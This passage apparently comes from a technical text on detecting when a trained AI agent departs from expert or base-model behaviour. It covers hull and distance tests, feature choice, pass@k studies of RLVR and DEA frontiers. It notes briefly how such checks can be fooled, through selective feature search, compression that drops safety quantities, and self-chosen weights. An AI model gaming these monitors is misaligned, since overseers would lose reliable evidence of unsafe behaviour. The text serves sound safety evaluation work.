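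The index can also mislead when the length of clear road varies. It normally measures distance from a frontier that assumes constant returns to scale, but speed at the crest does not rise in proportion to clear road. With one input and one output, M is then the change in speed per metre of clear road. An agent that drives like C in the first period (52 km/h with 40 m) and like B in the second (36 km/h with 20 m) would show a productivity gain of 38 per cent only because it had less clear road. If the output is the square of speed, for which constant returns hold, the index shows a fall of 4 per cent.

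### The choice of features

Every distance depends on the features that the developers chose, and this is the main weakness of the method. Suppose they record only speed. The chance that a new driver is faster than all 20 earlier ones is 1/21. The square of speed adds no new information, but if they include it as a second feature, all drivers lie on a curve, and every driver with a new speed falls outside the convex hull of the others. Someone who drives at 50 km/h is then outside the hull of two drivers who did 40 and 60, so ordinary driving appears novel.

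Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, new data almost never fall inside the hull of existing data. They cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull unless the number of earlier points exceeds about 2^(d/2)/d, which is about 1,100 for 30 dimensions and 10¹³ for 100.

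They also tested collections of images. A trained neural network turned each image into 512 numbers, and they kept 10, 20 or 30 of these at random. The table shows the percentage of test images that fell inside the hull of the training images.

| Images | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
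| ImageNet (photographs) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

The training sets had between 50,000 and a million images, far more than most collections of demonstrations. How hard it is to enclose a new point depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. In simulations by Balestriero and colleagues, points on a one-dimensional curve that wound through many dimensions were as hard to enclose as points that filled the space. The squared speed caused trouble for the same reason. Extra features that are exact weighted sums of existing ones do not make enclosing a point harder.

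These networks classify images well although most new images are outside the hull, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside it is a poor predictor of how well a network will perform. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that they had looked in the wrong space. He took the last hidden layer of several image classifiers, which had 128 neurons, and trained a second network to compress its activity into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. Four or eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy. In this compressed space, almost all test images fell inside the hull of the training images, although with 16 numbers about half did.

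In the 16-number case, distance from the nearest training image predicted errors better than whether an image was inside the hull. The networks were more likely to misclassify an image that was inside the hull but far from any training image, and they usually classified an image correctly if it was just outside the hull but close to a training image. The networks were simple, and the test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the result may not carry over to an agent that seeks out unusual actions.

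The rank test also works with this distance, because it works with any score that the developers compute in the same way for everyone. It would even detect the agent that drives through the crate, whose path is inside the convex hull of the experts who passed on either side but 2 m from the nearest expert. If held-out experts are usually within 30 cm of another expert, the agent ranks last. Unlike hull membership, however, distance to the nearest expert depends on units. Measuring position in centimetres instead of metres makes it count a hundred times as much relative to speed.

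Compressing the features can also hide unsafe behaviour. A network trained to reconstruct expert behaviour may drop a quantity that hardly varies among experts, because keeping it barely reduces the reconstruction error. If all the experts keep their brakes cool, the network may drop brake temperature, and an agent that overheats its brakes will then look ordinary. Developers should list the quantities that could matter for safety and keep them even if the network would drop them.

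Developers should choose which features to compare before they see any results. A developer who tries 20 independent sets of features and reports any p-value below 5 per cent will flag a perfect imitator 64 per cent of the time. A developer who wants the agent to pass can just as easily search for features on which it looks normal.

### Sampling the base model repeatedly

Features are harder to choose for language models because their behaviour is text. Researchers have therefore compared a trained model with its base model by having both attempt the same problems many times. If the base model also solves a problem given enough attempts, training may only have made an existing ability more reliable.

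The usual measure is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has a pass@256 of 92 per cent. Researchers estimate pass@k from a set of attempts as the chance that k of them, chosen at random, include a correct one. With 2 correct attempts out of 64, pass@8 is about 24 per cent. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, pass@k is the expected best score among k attempts, so it is an order-m frontier with m equal to k.

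Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this measure to models trained by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and rewards correct ones. On mathematics, programming and visual problems, the trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. On the AIME 2024 competition, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved.

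Lucky guesses could explain such a result, since a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. In a set of school mathematics questions, the base model had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of 25 such problems. In a check of only two problems, they also found that the base model was likely to write the trained model's answers. *Distillation*, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did raise the whole pass@k curve. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR as then practised stayed within the base model's abilities, and suggested that training with many rounds of interaction might go beyond them.

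Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, reached a similar result by counting individual questions. After training, more questions went from having verified successes to having none than the reverse. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objected to the measure and proposed a version of pass@k that counts an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct. It reports that RLVR promotes better reasoning by that standard.

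### Training that goes beyond the base model

Other experiments produced abilities that the base model did not show at any tested k. A model trained with RLVR normally cannot learn from a problem it never solves, because every attempt earns the same reward. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a solution for programming problems, which first gives the model partial credit for each test its program passes and later rewards it only for passing all of them. The model fully solved less than 1 per cent of problems for about 450 steps, and then its success rate rose until pass@k had improved by nearly 100 percentage points.

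How far a trained model stays ahead of its starting model seems to depend on what the starting model knew. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compares models with up to 512 attempts per problem. When the starting model had the component skills, the trained model stayed ahead even with many attempts, which suggests that it had learned to combine those skills. When the starting model had instead memorised the combined task, it caught up with the trained model after about 32 attempts.

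*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation of how a model can start solving long problems it almost never solved before, using only steps it already knew. The probabilities of getting each step right multiply. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each right 70 per cent of the time, it solves the problem about once in 1,250 attempts. Raising each step to 95 per cent lifts the success rate to 36 per cent.

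Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, question whether a falling pass@256 shows that a model has learned nothing new. They tracked problems that a base model with 7 billion parameters had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. They attribute this loss to continued training on problems the model can already solve. With eight attempts per problem, a single success suggests a success rate of about one in eight, at which pass@256 is already almost 100 per cent. Further training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it narrows the range of solutions the model tries.

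They therefore changed the training rule to focus on problems with few or no successes. When all eight attempts at a problem fail, training makes those wrong answers less likely. The table shows pass@256 for the base model, a standard method and the new rule.

| Problem set | Base model | Standard method | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
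| Minerva | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

The new rule removes the loss but adds little on the first three sets. The gain on AIME 2025 is larger, but it amounts to only three more problems solved out of 30. A problem that a model solves once in 1,000 attempts will go unsolved in 256 attempts 77 per cent of the time, so the model may already have had some of the "new" abilities without showing them in the first sample. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting which problems a model can no longer solve as well as its final score, since gains and losses can cancel out in a single total.

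The suggestion about interaction has some support. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave models a search tool and varied the number of attempts and the number of searches per attempt. Some questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts and up to five rounds of search, the base model solved 77 of 100 such questions and the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 81. A third model, trained to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 training problems, solved 73. On pure mathematics, which was not part of the training, reinforcement learning made no difference.

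The trained model's advantage over the base model is small. It gained five questions and lost one, and if gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven in either direction would occur 22 per cent of the time. The evidence for an advantage over the imitator is stronger. The trained model gained nine questions and lost one, and under the same assumption a split at least that uneven would occur about 2 per cent of the time.

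Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, also found that trained agents continued to outperform their base models as the number of attempts grew. But the advantage shrank, and sometimes reversed, when the agents had few turns. When a trained agent and its base model faced the same situation, the trained agent chose the better next action only 47 per cent of the time on a programming task and 43 per cent on a navigation game. After a deliberate mistake, these shares rose to 67 and 66 per cent. The agents had mainly become better at recovering from errors, which helps little when an action cannot be undone.

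Their measurements also show why developers should compare whole runs, since a test that examined one action at a time could miss most of the departure. Under the base model, the trained agent's individual actions had an average negative log probability of 12.2, only slightly higher than the 10.3 for the base model's own actions. Over a complete successful run, however, the trained agent's responses were more probable under its own policy than under the base model by about 228 nats, or a factor of 10⁹⁹. Zhu and colleagues included the agent's written reasoning in this total, and the runs were long, so the total is not directly comparable with the budgets of 10 and 20 nats described earlier.

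Together, these results show that the base model's sampled successes are an unreliable upper bound on what training can achieve. Standard RLVR on single answers often stays below that bound, but partial credit, a different training rule or longer interaction can take a model past it. If a base model fails at something in all 256 attempts, that is therefore only weak evidence that the trained agent will never do it.

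Pass@k counts correct answers. It does not measure harm, and neither does distance from a hull. A model can gain a dangerous ability in the same way as a useful one.

### Efficiency frontiers for AI systems

Researchers already apply DEA to AI systems, but for its original purpose in economics. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CP-AGENT*, built an agent for competitive programming and plotted its accuracy against its average cost per problem. For each of three language models, they drew a DEA frontier with variable returns through the available methods. Their agent was on all three frontiers, so no mixture of the other methods was both cheaper and more accurate.

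Wong, Das and Dhami (2026), in *The Token Efficiency Index*, compare how 39 organisations spend money on AI coding tools. Two of their three measures are of how well an organisation reuses text that a model has already processed, and the third is the share of its usage that goes to expensive models. A form of DEA called *benefit of the doubt* gives each organisation the weights that make its own score as high as possible, provided that no organisation scores above 1 with the same weights. Seven organisations scored 1, several of them with nearly all the weight on one measure. Wong and colleagues also calculate an order-m version to reduce the influence of outliers.

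Both studies measure cost efficiency, not safety. An organisation that moves beyond the current frontier has found a cheaper way to work, so nobody needs to limit how far it goes. The generous weights would also be a poor choice for judging safety, because a car that never speeds could earn a perfect score if all the weight were placed on speeding, however often it hit other cars. A safety score would need weights that the vehicle's developers cannot choose in its favour, or a separate limit for each kind of harm, as in CoCoRL.
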